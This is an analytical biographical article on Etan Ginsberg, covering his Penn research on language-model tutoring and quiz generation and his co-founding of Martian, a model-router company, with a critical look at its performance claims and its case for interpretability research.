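# Etan Ginsberg: from research at the University of Pennsylvania to co-founding Martian

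## Early companies and language-model research at Penn, 2012 to 2022

Etan Ginsberg is an entrepreneur and AI researcher who founded the San Francisco company Martian with Shriyash Upadhyay. Martian's first product was a model router, software that chooses which of several language models should answer each request. The company later began researching how such models work internally. Before Martian, Ginsberg started two other companies and worked at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) on teaching software that uses language models. Few sources cover those years, and most are interviews and press releases based on accounts from the founders or their investors, so the source of each claim matters.

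A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is the model that appears most often in Ginsberg's early work. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. For instance, a developer who wants quiz questions might give the model thousands of passages, each with a good question. Interpretability is research into how a trained model arrives at its outputs. This is hard because training produces a huge array of numbers that nobody wrote or can read the way a programmer reads a program.

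### Two companies before Penn

Ginsberg described both earlier companies to Unite.AI, a news site about artificial intelligence. The first, from 2012, was a platform for the sport of American Ninja Warrior, a televised obstacle-course competition. The second, which Ginsberg co-founded in 2017, was an asset manager that used sentiment analysis of social media, in which software estimates how favourably people feel about something from their posts. Sentiment analysis is a standard task in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language.

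That detail matters because accounts of the founders' earlier companies differ. When Martian launched in November 2023, its press release, published by its investor Prosus as *Martian Invents Model Router that Beats GPT-4* (2023), said the two founders "have sold their previous NLP companies". In FinSMEs' *Martian, Joint Interview with Co-CEOs Etan Ginsberg and Shriyash Upadhyay*, they said they had "founded and exited NLP companies in the 2010s". (An exit is when founders turn their stake into money, usually by selling the company.) G2's *About Martian*, a company description on a software-review site, says the whole team had "built and sold multiple NLP companies". But a short first-person profile of Ginsberg on Founderlodge, a directory of start-up funding rounds, makes the smaller claim of two companies, both with revenue, "one of which was a successful exit".

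The smaller claim is probably right for Ginsberg, although a directory page is weak evidence. It is specific to him, it matches the two companies in the Unite.AI interview, and founders rarely understate their own record. The plural versions could still be true of the pair if Upadhyay had also sold a company. They would also fit Ginsberg's case if the one company he sold was the asset manager, which plainly worked with language. But this is a guess, because none of the four accounts names a company that was sold or gives a buyer, price or date.

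The dates given for the founders' research are also imprecise. In the Prosus release, Aaron Jacobson of the venture firm NEA credits them with peer-reviewed research "since 2016". According to the same release, their LLM research at Penn began in 2020, and the earliest known paper by both of them is from 2022. Jacobson may have had earlier work by Upadhyay in mind, but nothing else supports the 2016 date for Ginsberg.

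### Penn and the tutor

The founders told FinSMEs that they met in 2020 at Penn, where both were doing AI research. The Information, a technology news outlet, described both as Penn graduates who had researched AI there. Penn Engineering lists an Etan J. Ginsberg in its directory of personal websites, without a degree or dates, under the same username as in the author's address on the 2022 paper. Ginsberg's degree, subject and years of study are not on the public record.

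Ginsberg says memory competitions, in which people memorise things like the order of a pack of cards, motivated the work on education. By Ginsberg's account, that work led to a tutoring program that used a large language model to explain, correct and guide. Ginsberg has dated the tutor to 2020 and called it the first of its kind. Ginsberg has also reported that it raised students' performance by 0.3 standard deviations and that it was used in Bhutan. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

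Readers can check some of this against three papers the pair wrote with the Penn computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch. The first paper had five other authors.

### Quiz questions from a textbook

Good quiz questions take teachers a long time to write, and most earlier question generators needed a person to mark the answer in the text first. In *A Feasibility Study of Answer-Agnostic Question Generation for Education*, Dugan, Miltsakaki and colleagues (2022) tested a model that selected the answers itself. They used a version of Google's T5 language model that another developer had fine-tuned on a public collection of questions and answers, and ran it on three chapters of a textbook about language processing. For each sentence, the program picked at most one possible answer and wrote a question to fit it.

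The first results were poor. Three research assistants judged a random sample of 100 questions, and by majority vote only 33% were good enough to use directly as flashcards. Most of the others were irrelevant to the chapter or made no sense without the passage. The assistants disagreed, for example, on "What is another important step in text processing?", because a student who sees it on a flashcard cannot know which steps came before.

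The model wrote much better questions when the text was summarized first. With summaries written by the assistants, the share of acceptable questions rose to 83%, and the share of relevant ones rose from 61% to 95%. The model was bad at picking out what mattered, and a summary already had that done. Summaries from a second language model, BART, raised the acceptable share to about half, but the questions covered less of the textbook. Only 60% of its key terms appeared in the questions or answers, compared with 86% with human summaries and 89% with the full text.

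The 83% figure warrants some caution because the three assistants who judged the questions had also written the summaries and became co-authors, and Dugan and colleagues do not say that the judges were blind to each question's source. Agreement between the judges was also only fair. Still, the 50-point increase is large, and the authors had a plausible reason for it. The paper does not specify what each author contributed, including Ginsberg.

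### A quiz platform and the 0.3 figure

Upadhyay and Ginsberg listed Martian as their affiliation on their next paper, and by then question generation had become a product. *Learn With Martian* (Upadhyay, Ginsberg and Callison-Burch, 2023) describes Learn, a platform to which an instructor uploads a textbook, lecture notes or recordings. BERT, an older Google model, first picks out the main sentences, an idea taken from the 2022 study. GPT-3, OpenAI's programming model Codex and a fine-tuned T5 then write far more questions than the course needs. For a 20-question assignment, the platform might write 200, rank them with BERT and show the best 20 to the course staff, who accept, reject or edit each one.

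Students then meet the questions through spaced repetition, a method in which material comes back at intervals so that they do not forget it. The obvious objection is that they may learn the answer to one question by heart and never grasp the idea behind it. Learn therefore groups questions by concept and varies them, asking perhaps about the running time of an algorithm in one week and about an application of it in another. (Someone with an interest in memory competitions would recognise the method.)

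The trial took place in Penn's introductory course on artificial intelligence, which had two sections of about 300 students each. One section kept its traditional weekly reading quizzes, while the other switched to Learn after three weeks. The section that switched averaged 0.29 standard deviations higher on exams. Of the students who had used both systems, 83% preferred Learn and 11% preferred the quizzes.

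The figure of about 0.3 appears to come from this published study, since the numbers nearly match. Upadhyay and colleagues randomized whole sections rather than individual students, and there were only two, so any other difference between the sections could also have affected the result. For example, the section with the old quizzes was entirely online, while students in the Learn section could also attend in person. Upadhyay and colleagues disclose this and say that exam scores from earlier semesters gave them no reason to expect a gap, but they do not print those scores. Chance differences between the students in each section are a smaller concern, since with 300 students on each side they would typically shift the gap by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

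Even if the reported gain is accurate, language models may have contributed little to it. Students using Learn reviewed material from earlier weeks as well as the current reading, and the paper cites a review of 63 studies that found an average benefit of 0.46 standard deviations from spaced practice, more than the whole effect in the trial. Teaching assistants had also written some of the questions. The paper also reports that each additional 15 minutes of study on Learn was associated with exam scores 0.08 standard deviations higher, but diligent students both study more and score better, so this is weak evidence that the software helped.

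"Tutor" is also a loose description of Learn, which sets quizzes and schedules reviews but does not talk a student through a mistake. The claim about Bhutan relies on Ginsberg's own account, because the paper does not mention the country. The paper reports more than 1,000 students, in courses at Penn, and says that every class that had tested the tool by then was in computer science.

### A code scratchpad for a maths tutor

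In the third paper, *Improving Mathematics Tutoring With A Code Scratchpad* (2023), Upadhyay, Ginsberg and Callison-Burch studied tutoring in the fuller sense. They asked whether GPT-3 could solve a problem, explain the solution and tell students where they went wrong, as a traditional tutoring program does. They present this as a feasibility study and cite no earlier LLM tutor of their own, which seems slightly at odds with the claim to have built the first one in 2020. It does not refute the claim, since Upadhyay and Ginsberg may have built a tutor they never wrote up.

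A scratchpad here is space where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the student never sees it. The paper compared scratchpads of ordinary text with scratchpads in which the model writes a short Python program. In one example, a zoo cage holds 95 snakes and 61 alligators, 64 of the snakes are hiding, and the student must find how many snakes are not hiding. With a code scratchpad, the model names each quantity, so that 95 becomes "snakes" and 64 becomes "hiding_snakes", and the last line subtracts "hiding_snakes" from "snakes". The computer can run the program to get 31, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The model then turns the program into an explanation in plain English.

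If a student answers 92 by adding the alligators to the snakes before subtracting 64, the tutor can compare that answer with the program. The prompt asks the model to describe the approaches in the correct and incorrect solutions and explain why the incorrect one fails. The program names the number of alligators but doesn't use it in the final subtraction, so the student's mistake is easy to locate. A paragraph of loose reasoning can leave a step implicit, and a correction based on that paragraph can miss the step.

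For the test, Upadhyay and colleagues used SVAMP, a collection of 1,000 arithmetic word problems that other researchers had designed to make models give wrong answers, for instance by including unnecessary numbers. A computer checked the solutions, and human annotators judged the explanations and corrections.

| Task | Code scratchpad | Text scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 79.4% | 63.7% |
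| Explaining the solution | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Correcting a wrong answer | 99.0% | 78.1% |
| All three | 77.7% | 48.7% |

The last row, the product of the three above it, estimates how often the tutor would get through the whole sequence without a failure. Nearly all of the advantage comes from solving and correcting. The two were about equally good at explanations. Explanations from text were more often free of wrong steps, while those from code were more often complete, because a program with a missing step tends not to run.

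Some of the gap between the text and code results may come from the model and not the scratchpad, because the results come from two different versions of GPT-3, one of them specialised for programming. The paper acknowledges that only these two versions were compared. No pupils took part; the model produced the wrong answers that it then had to correct. The 208 annotators agreed only weakly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Even the better system failed on more than a fifth of grade-school problems. The researchers hoped that pointing out such limits would discourage schools from using the technology too early.

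### From tutor to infrastructure

Ginsberg says the move away from education began with the pair's work on small models, which they had been training on the outputs of larger ones such as GPT-3. In this technique, a form of distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers to many prompts and fine-tunes a small model to give the same answers. The small model is much cheaper to run, and in the scratchpad paper Upadhyay and colleagues expected distillation to lower the cost for the schools most in need.

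But a small model that imitates a large one well on some prompts can do badly on others, and a developer cannot tell which from an average score. According to Ginsberg, this led the pair to ask why models differ and which one to use. They had already faced the choice of model in practice. Upadhyay and colleagues used four models in Learn, with BERT for summarising and ranking and the other three for writing questions, and in the maths study the choice of GPT-3 version and scratchpad changed the share of problems solved by almost 16 points. Interpretability research studies why models differ. After the pair founded Martian, the company used a router, software that tries to choose the right model for each prompt.

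## Founding Martian and launching the model router, 2022 to early 2024

Ginsberg and Upadhyay founded Martian in 2022 or early 2023, but sources disagree on the year. The company directory Speeda Edge lists 2022, and another directory, Startups.fm, lists 2020. General Catalyst, a venture firm that invested in Martian, lists 2023 on its jobs site.

The primary sources only show that the company existed by a certain point. Martian posted a demo of its router on 26 March 2023. In July 2023 Upadhyay and colleagues published their maths-tutoring paper, which gives withmartian.com email addresses for both founders. A start in 2022 fits the March demo a little better, since a 2023 start would have left the founders under three months to set up a company and build something to show. But people often build a product before they incorporate, so this is weak evidence. General Catalyst's date may be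 the year of its investment. NEA, another investor, also gives 2023, but only as the year it first invested. A certificate of incorporation would settle the question. It would probably be under Martian Learning Inc., the legal name in SiliconANGLE's *Martian debuts novel AI model mapping technology* (2023).

The 2020 date probably refers to the founders' research, which began before the company existed. They told Cerebral Valley, a newsletter that interviews AI start-ups, that they began studying how to use several models together in 2020. On its home page after the seed round, Martian mentioned two and a half years of research on evaluating language models, which would put the start in 2021 if the founders were counting back from the launch.

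Martian explains its name on its 2026 home page, *Understanding Intelligence*, by comparing AI models to alien minds that have landed on Earth. The name also refers to a group of Hungarian-born scientists nicknamed "the Martians", including Edward Teller, Leo Szilard and John von Neumann. Szilard had joked that aliens were already on Earth and called themselves Hungarians.

### From a new kind of model to a router

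Martian's stated aim was to replace the transformer. In the Founderlodge profile, Ginsberg wrote, "I'm developing a safer alternative to the transformer architecture." According to the accompanying company description, the transformer allowed models to train on enough data to handle language, but how those models worked remained opaque. Martian wanted a design that worked equally well and was completely transparent, so that developers could guarantee that an AI would never break the law or, once AI became very powerful, that it would not end humanity.

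This was a very ambitious goal for a start-up. The first of those guarantees would require more than transparency, because someone would also have to define breaking the law precisely enough to check a program against the definition.

The founders told Cerebral Valley that the mission came first and that the router was their way to start on it. They may be right, but no dated document shows that they had the mission before the router. The description on Founderlodge refers to GPT-4 as an existing model, so it was probably written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, less than two weeks before Martian's demo. By the launch in November, the company was also describing a somewhat different plan, which was to convert existing models into simpler forms that people could study. It called this technique Model Mapping, and the router was the first tool it had built that way.

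Prediction connects the two projects. A router has to choose a model before any model has answered, because running all of them on every prompt would cost more than running the best one. Martian says in *How The Router Works* that Model Mapping lets it predict how well a model will do on a request without running the model.

If one model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly and another answers 70, including 10 of the 20 that the first gets wrong, a perfect router would get 90 right. A router that chose at random would get about 75, which is worse than always using the first model. So a router is only worth having if it predicts well which model will answer correctly, and a company that sells one has a reason to study where models fail. The company can also start selling routers long before anyone has a replacement for the transformer.

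By default, the router picked the model with the best predicted performance, but customers could set their own trade-off between quality and price. *Hello World!*, Martian's guide for developers, describes settings for the maximum cost per request and for how much a customer would pay for an answer that is 10% better. If a customer sets the second at one cent, the router should choose a model that costs half a cent more for a 10% improvement, but not one that costs two cents more.

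### Demo, launch and beta

Martian first showed the router publicly on 26 March 2023, in a post on Twitter (now X) with a link to a video. Cerebral Valley later wrote that Martian "released the first public model router" that month, but in the post Martian called it only a preview of a demo and said that "soon" people would not have to worry about which model to use.

Martian officially launched on 15 November 2023. In its launch press release (2023), the company announced a $9 million seed round from NEA, Prosus Ventures, Carya Venture Partners and General Catalyst. It also said it was emerging from stealth (working without publicity), although it had posted its demo almost eight months earlier. The Information reported that NEA and Prosus Ventures had co-led the round, while Martian's home page named only NEA as the lead.

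Martian had five people at the time, according to The Information. FinSMEs called both founders co-CEOs in its interview that day, but the press release uses only "co-founder" for each.

In public statements at the launch, Ginsberg mostly argued that companies should not settle on one model. Ginsberg said in the press release that routing is "fundamentally about understanding how [models] work". Ginsberg also argued that choosing one model for each task was not enough, because different models do better on different inputs even within a task such as summarising or coding, and that a company would need a whole engineering team working around the clock to know every model's strengths and weaknesses.

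Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, was less sure that companies would buy this. Thurai told SiliconANGLE that many large companies had already built their own systems for choosing between models, and that Martian was asking them to trust its judgement over their own research. Martian would also have to update its performance data daily because new models were coming out almost every day. Thurai still thought there was a market for the product.

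Thurai's comments also cast doubt on the founders' claim to FinSMEs that "we invented model routing, and we're the first to market." If companies were already routing requests in-house, Martian did not invent the idea. In September 2023, The Information described Martian as one of the earliest in a group of start-ups that matched tasks to cheaper models. Martian seems to have been an early seller of routing, and perhaps the first to offer it as a general service.

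The beta, a test version open to customers, followed on 18 December 2023. Some customers must have had access earlier, because the founders were already quoting savings from customers' live products in November. New users could test the router before relying on it. According to Martian's *Benchmarking Router*, a developer could keep using an existing model through Martian while the router ran on the same requests in the background. Martian then sent a report comparing the answers, speed and cost, and the developer could decide whether to switch. This was a sensible answer to Thurai's worry about trust, although Martian wrote the report itself.

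In January 2024 Martian also published a leaderboard of companies that run language models for other developers, such as Together, Fireworks and Replicate. By about March it had told Cerebral Valley that developers at more than 300 companies, "from Amazon to Zapier", used its software. A single engineer trying the software would be enough for an employer to be counted, so this can't be read as 300 companies adopting the router. For September 2024, Speeda Edge gives a smaller figure of 300 or more engineers, at companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Zapier.

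### A recruit from Penn

The founders also told Cerebral Valley that one of them (the interview does not separate their answers) gave a talk about Martian's work at Penn, their old university, in late 2023. A doctoral student named Ben came up afterwards, called it "the most important problem anyone can possibly work on", and left his PhD programme to join the company. Ben was working on ways to extract features and algorithms from transformers. The founders hoped to use the results to improve the router in the short term and eventually to turn whole models into readable code.

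They said that engineers had also left Google and Microsoft to join them, and that professors had offered to leave academia. These are the company's own recruiting stories, and the interview doesn't include Ben's surname or the others' names. But Ben's job shows that by early 2024 Martian was paying for interpretability research as well as work on the router.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Martian's main evidence for the router was a test against OpenAI's GPT-4 on openai/evals, OpenAI's public collection of test tasks. The founders told FinSMEs that the router matched or beat GPT-4 on more than 88% of the tasks, at 20% lower cost on average. They added that the router had selected models only by accuracy and similar measures. The saving therefore came from prompts for which the model predicted to do best was also cheaper.

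The 88% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ties with GPT-4. A router that sent every prompt to GPT-4 would tie on every task and save nothing. Martian's router must have done worse than GPT-4 on the remaining tasks, up to 12% of them. The founders said it outperformed GPT-4 overall but did not tell FinSMEs by how much, and a customer would most want to know the size of the wins and losses. Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*, a summary of the company's launch blog post, gives a different figure of 91.8% of tasks. Both figures could be true, since 91.8% is more than 88%, or they could come from different runs.

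The claims about cost vary much more widely:

| Reduction in cost | As a percentage | Where it applied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth, on average | 20% | openai/evals | FinSMEs |
| More than 30 times | About 97% or more | Some tasks in openai/evals | FinSMEs |
| Up to 12 times | About 92% | Some customers' live products | FinSMEs |
| 80 times | About 99% | One example with customer data, 2024 | Cerebral Valley |

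Prices at the time make these differences plausible. According to the press release, GPT-4 cost 30 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. If all requests are the same length, sending about a fifth of them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest to GPT-4 saves 20%. Cutting a GPT-4 bill by a factor of 12 would require sending about 95% of requests to the cheaper model. So the customers with the largest savings had probably been using an expensive model for mostly easy work. Those savings were real, but a developer could have found much of them by testing one cheaper model.

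The 80-fold example is harder to explain this way. It involved a program that looks up customer data and answers questions from it. GPT-4 answered about 70% of the questions correctly, and Martian reported 95% for its router at one-eightieth of the cost. At the launch prices, sending everything to GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cut the cost only 30-fold, so most requests must have gone to even cheaper models. Those models would have had to answer correctly at least five-sixths of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. This is possible, especially with models a developer has fine-tuned for the job, but this is a single example that the company picked.

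It is also unclear whether the savings account for Martian's own fee. Speeda Edge lists a price of $20 per 5,000 requests, or 0.4 cents each. If an answer from GPT-4 cost 6 cents, a 20% saving would be 1.2 cents, and the fee would be a third of that. On short requests to a cheap model, the fee could exceed the price of the answer.

Martian ran the tests itself, as Ginsberg acknowledged at the launch with the words "in our tests". With the beta in December it shared a Colab notebook, a document that runs code in a web browser, so that others could reproduce the openai/evals result. Outsiders could use the notebook to check the scores, but it would not show them how the router made its choices. They also could not use it to check customers' savings or the founders' claim that people preferred some of Martian's custom routers to GPT-4 more than 90% of the time.

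A successful rerun would also not show how well the router worked on other tasks. The tasks in openai/evals were public, and Martian could have tuned its router on them. In *Benchmarking Router*, the company warned developers that early tests on a new application might not give the best results, because the router would not yet have adapted to it. A new customer could therefore reasonably have expected less than the published result, at least at first.

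Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the other models that Martian routed between in 2023, so these results are not a guide to what routing can do today. According to Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), companies say that routing cuts the cost of running models by double-digit percentages, in some cases up to 30%. That is close to Martian's 20% average in 2023 but far below the 12-fold savings of its best customers.

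## The founders' case that routing pays for interpretability

Ginsberg and Upadhyay argued that selling a router gives a company much more commercial reason to study how models work than selling the models does. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how a router chooses between models and how much better it would choose if its makers knew what happens inside each one.

### How a router chooses

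A router like Martian's predicts the quality and cost of each model's answer to a prompt, then sends the prompt to one model based on the customer's trade-off between the two.

IBM Research's *An air traffic controller for LLMs* (2024) calls this predictive routing. Non-predictive routers run several models on the prompt and keep the best answer. Cascading routers try the cheapest model first and move up until an answer is good enough. Both can compare or check real answers, but the customer has to pay and wait for each one.

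An invented example shows how accurate a predictive router must be to beat the better of two models. Suppose that of 100 prompts, model A answers 70 correctly, model B answers 60, and both answer the same 45 correctly. Then only A succeeds on 25 prompts, only B succeeds on 15, and both fail on 15. A perfect router would score 85. The router's choice affects the score only on the 40 prompts where exactly one model succeeds. If it picks the right model on those with probability p, it will score 45 + 40p on average, which beats A's 70 only if p is above 0.625. The threshold is above one half because always choosing A is already right on 25 of the 40. A coin flip would score 65 on average, and a router that is right on 80% of the 40 would score 77, a little under half of the possible gain over A.

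A router can save money on the other 60 prompts. If B costs a tenth as much as A and all prompts are the same length, a perfect router would send A only the 25 prompts that A alone can answer, and the bill would fall by about two-thirds.

Martian's home page used a more optimistic example. Anna scores 70% on a test and Ben scores 30%, and sending each question to the right student gets 100%. Five students who score 20% each could also get 100% together, as long as their correct answers don't overlap. Martian states that condition, but real models' correct answers overlap a lot, since a question that is easy for one model is usually easy for another. If Anna's and Ben's correct answers were independent rather than non-overlapping, a perfect router would get 79%.

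Overlap between models can eliminate the gain in accuracy from routing. *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration* (2025) routed questions about videos among three sizes of the same model. The best mix scored 65.58%, while the largest model alone scored 65.74%. Routing still saved computation, because the mix used models about a quarter smaller on average. Routing among models from different companies could probably improve accuracy more than routing among three sizes of one model.

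### Model Mapping

According to the Prosus release, Model Mapping might turn a model's matrices of numbers into a program people can read. The release also called the router "the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability", the search for the internal computations behind a model's behaviour. But the router came before any such program. In May 2024, Martian still listed turning transformers into readable programs among the applications it was developing.

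Upadhyay told the news site VentureBeat in 2024 that a model "contains enough information to predict its own behavior". This is true of any model, since you can run it and see what it does. The hard part is predicting what it will do with less computation. VentureBeat listed the methods Martian used: compression, quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely), distillation and specialised models. These are mostly standard ways to make a stand-in that takes less computation to run than the original. If the stand-in fails on a prompt, the original will probably fail too. But the stand-in need not be any easier to understand. A quantized model, for example, is the same unreadable array of numbers with each number rounded.

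Martian's blog gave a more mathematical account. Plushcap's *Model Mapping*, a summary of one post, describes the use of functors, a tool from category theory. A functor translates one system into another while preserving how steps combine. If a network performs step f and then step g, translating the two steps together gives the same result as translating each one and joining the translations. Such a translation would let researchers check a program against a network piece by piece, then use ordinary software tools to test whether the program is safe.

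Plushcap's *Scaling AI Interpretability*, a summary of another post, adds that Martian wanted to build the mapping from relationships in the data rather than from a model's internal details, so that people would not have to inspect each model by hand. Its example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

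No known paper from Martian gives the algorithm, names a language model that the company has converted, or measures how faithfully the resulting program matches the original. There is also no known comparison of Martian's router with and without Model Mapping, the result that would matter most for the founders' argument. By January 2026, the company's description had become looser. Martian was describing "simplified representations" that keep the important information about a model's performance, accuracy and ethical behaviour, a description that would almost fit a table of each model's test scores.

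### The argument in the interviews

The founders made their case most fully to Cerebral Valley in early 2024. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe without understanding how it works inside.
2. The largest AI companies sell capability, so they put their money into making models more capable and too little into interpretability.
3. A router improves as its makers understand the models better.
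4. So a routing company has a commercial reason to pay for interpretability research.

In the Prosus release, Ginsberg said that the better one understands models, "the more effectively you can route between them". This is the only part of the founders' case attributed to Ginsberg individually. The rest comes from the joint interview with Cerebral Valley.

In their joint interview with FinSMEs, the founders gave a different reason to build a router. They said that releasing powerful tools, such as a router, was the best way to be sure they understood AI. On this view, the router also tests the research, because its predictions turn out right or wrong every day.

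The founders also told Cerebral Valley why it mattered that Martian in particular did this work. They contrasted it with opening a hot-dog stand, which helps with hunger but is not very valuable because someone else will open one if you don't. They said of interpretability, "Without Martian, nobody else is going to do this."

### Understanding and guarantees

To explain why safety requires understanding, the founders asked readers to imagine a sorting program that mostly works but sometimes fails, and whose inputs and outputs are all anyone can see. A programmer could rephrase the inputs or patch particular outputs, much as developers do with prompts and fine-tuning, but could not debug the program or prove that it always sorts correctly.

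This is a good argument about guarantees, because tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He says developers can find jailbreaks only by trial, but looking inside a model might let them block them all systematically.

It is much less clear that anyone can reach the level of understanding a guarantee would require. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now works directly on particular safety problems, measuring its progress on them. One team's judgement doesn't show that full reverse-engineering is impossible, but it suggests that for now, interpretability is more likely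 to help with specific risks than to provide the guarantees the founders had in mind.

### What the large companies pay for

The claim that nobody else would do the research was wrong. Google DeepMind's team is one counterexample. According to Plushcap's summary, Martian's post on scaling interpretability begins with advances by Anthropic and OpenAI. Martian also says on its 2026 home page that its researchers include people who developed Anthropic's interpretability efforts.

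Start-ups do it too. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that many individual units in a language model are easier to describe than researchers had thought. Goodfire also sells interpretability directly, without a router. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, describes how the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses such methods to catch personal data before it reaches outside providers.

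The more modest claim, that large companies spend too little on interpretability, is harder to dismiss. The founders pointed out that these companies spend most of the billions they raise on training new models, and that an excellent interpretability team can still be far too small. Martian repeated the argument after safety researchers left OpenAI, according to Plushcap's *AI Safety vs Capitalism*. The departures are some evidence about OpenAI's priorities, though safety research covers much more than interpretability.

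Companies that sell models also have a commercial reason to do interpretability research. Amodei writes that customers avoid AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A company that could set those limits could sell its models to those customers. The founders therefore needed to show that a router seller has a stronger reason to do the research.

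### Routing without looking inside

The weakest part of the argument is the link between understanding and routing, because "understanding" a model can mean knowing what it is good at or knowing how it produces its answers. Safety guarantees would need the second kind of understanding, but a router can do well with just the first.

IBM researchers trained a router on public benchmark results, so that it learned each model's strengths from past scores. They tested it on RouterBench, a framework for testing routers that Martian launched in 2024. The router outperformed each of the 11 models it could choose from. It was only slightly better than GPT-4, the best of them, but it saved 5 cents per query.

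Other routers learn from people's preferences. RouteLLM, also from 2024, used people's votes on which of two answers was better. Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, built its router Max the same way. Arena has more than 3 million votes covering over 400 models, according to Sacra's *Preference-Based Model Router*.

Newer research systems don't examine the models' internals either. The one in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) reads the prompt and the first few tokens (words or parts of words) that each model writes. In *SciOrch* (2026), researchers trained a model to delegate scientific questions to others, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developers keep their internals private. In six of nine disciplines, the model it called most often also scored best alone,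 or tied for best. In energy, it sent every question to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of what it learned could have come from a ranking of the models' scores in each discipline.

The founders' own accounts also suggest that routing can improve without interpretability. They told Cerebral Valley that they had seen large gains from routing among only the models available from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies sold access to their models without releasing them, so Martian almost certainly had to learn about them from their outputs. In an interview around the launch, Ginsberg said a customer could also send Martian a measure of success, such as how long people used an app in each session, and Martian would tune that customer's router to raise it. This could work well without anyone learning why one model kept people in the app for longer.

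Even when internal information helps, a company may not need to understand it. A developer can train a simple classifier on a model's raw internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is made up. Latent Space reports that such classifiers sometimes do better than the more readable features from sparse autoencoders. A routing company would have good reason to use the classifier, since its customers pay for accurate predictions, not explanations.

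When Martian set out the goals of its interpretability prize in 2025, it acknowledged that a sceptic could reasonably complain that the field had produced few tools engineers rely on. The admission was awkward because Martian had presented its router at launch as the first commercial application of mechanistic interpretability.

### Where looking inside might help

The founders' best reply builds on what they told FinSMEs: "it's easy to make a router, but it's hard to make a good router". IBM's researchers warn that predictive routers, which learn from past results, may be less accurate on queries unlike those in their training data. These routers also have few results to learn from when a model is new. If Martian knew why a model fails at certain tasks, it might predict failures on prompts that nobody had tested, or judge a new model on the day it came out.

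Small improvements in prediction could also be worth a lot to customers, who would pay for them. The founders gave the example of an AI agent that takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and so completes the task correctly only 37% of the time. If better routing halved the error rate, the agent would succeed 61% of the time (assuming errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task).

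This reply makes interpretability a reasonable bet for a routing company, but there is no public evidence that it has worked. A fair test would take two routers with the same models and training prompts, give only one of them information from inside the models, and compare them on unfamiliar prompts. Any improvement would also have to justify its cost, since a company can often improve a router more cheaply by collecting more test results. The router also has to earn enough to pay for the research. Semafor's *Startup Sapiom routes clients’ AI to lowest-cost tokens* suggested in August 2026 that routing may already be a commodity, which would make that harder.

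### Expert orchestration

By 2025 Martian's researchers were making a case for routing that did not depend on interpretability. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) proposes "expert orchestration", in which a router draws on thousands of general and specialised models. Its ten authors include Upadhyay but not Ginsberg. According to the abstract, the framework focuses on "what models do well rather than how they work internally", which is almost the reverse of Ginsberg's 2023 description of routing.

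In this design, separate programs called judges score models' answers for qualities such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. Developers use the scores to train routers, and users say which qualities matter for a given request. The system can also split up a large task, so that one model writes a plan, a supervisor model reviews it and other models carry it out. This gives operators points where they can monitor the work, limits how much any one model controls, and lets them replace a model that proves untrustworthy. None of these safeguards requires examining a model's internals.

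Quirke and colleagues also make a different argument about incentives. They say an orchestration company has to keep accurate, independent evaluations of many models because its routing depends on them. They also expect it to publish leaderboards, so that the maker of a good specialised model can win business without building a rival to GPT-4. The founders had already told Cerebral Valley that they hoped routing would lead to many small, specialised AIs rather than one dominant model.

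This version has better support. Quirke and colleagues cite a RouterBench result that the quality of a cascading router depends heavily on the quality of its judge, so a routing company does have a direct reason to pay for good evaluation. It has less reason to publish what it finds, since detailed scores would help competitors build their own routers. (Martian did publish RouterBench and a leaderboard of model providers, so this worry may be overstated in its case.)

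Quirke and colleagues discuss several objections. A few companies might come to dominate orchestration, as a few now dominate models. Splitting up requests can add delay and cost. Critics also told them that profit does not fully explain the behaviour of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are or were becoming public benefit corporations, whose directors can weigh social welfare alongside profit.

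The paper leaves a harder objection unanswered. The founders had criticised the large companies because selling capability pushes them to advance it. A company whose router outperforms every single model is also selling capability, and it also earns more as AI improves and people use it more. According to the paper's conclusion, expert orchestration could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, earlier than single general models would.

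## Martian's turn to interpretability research and Ginsberg's role, 2024 to 2026

Martian was still mainly selling its router in September 2024, when the consulting firm Accenture announced that its venture arm had invested in the company on undisclosed terms. Accenture planned to add the router to switchboard, its existing service for testing, comparing and deploying language models, so that clients could use a different model for each prompt. The router would also redirect prompts when a provider's service went down and add new models automatically.

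Accenture had its own system for choosing models and still wanted Martian's router, which is some evidence against Andy Thurai's 2023 doubt that large companies with such systems would want it. But Accenture announced only a plan, and the number of clients that ended up using the router is not publicly known.

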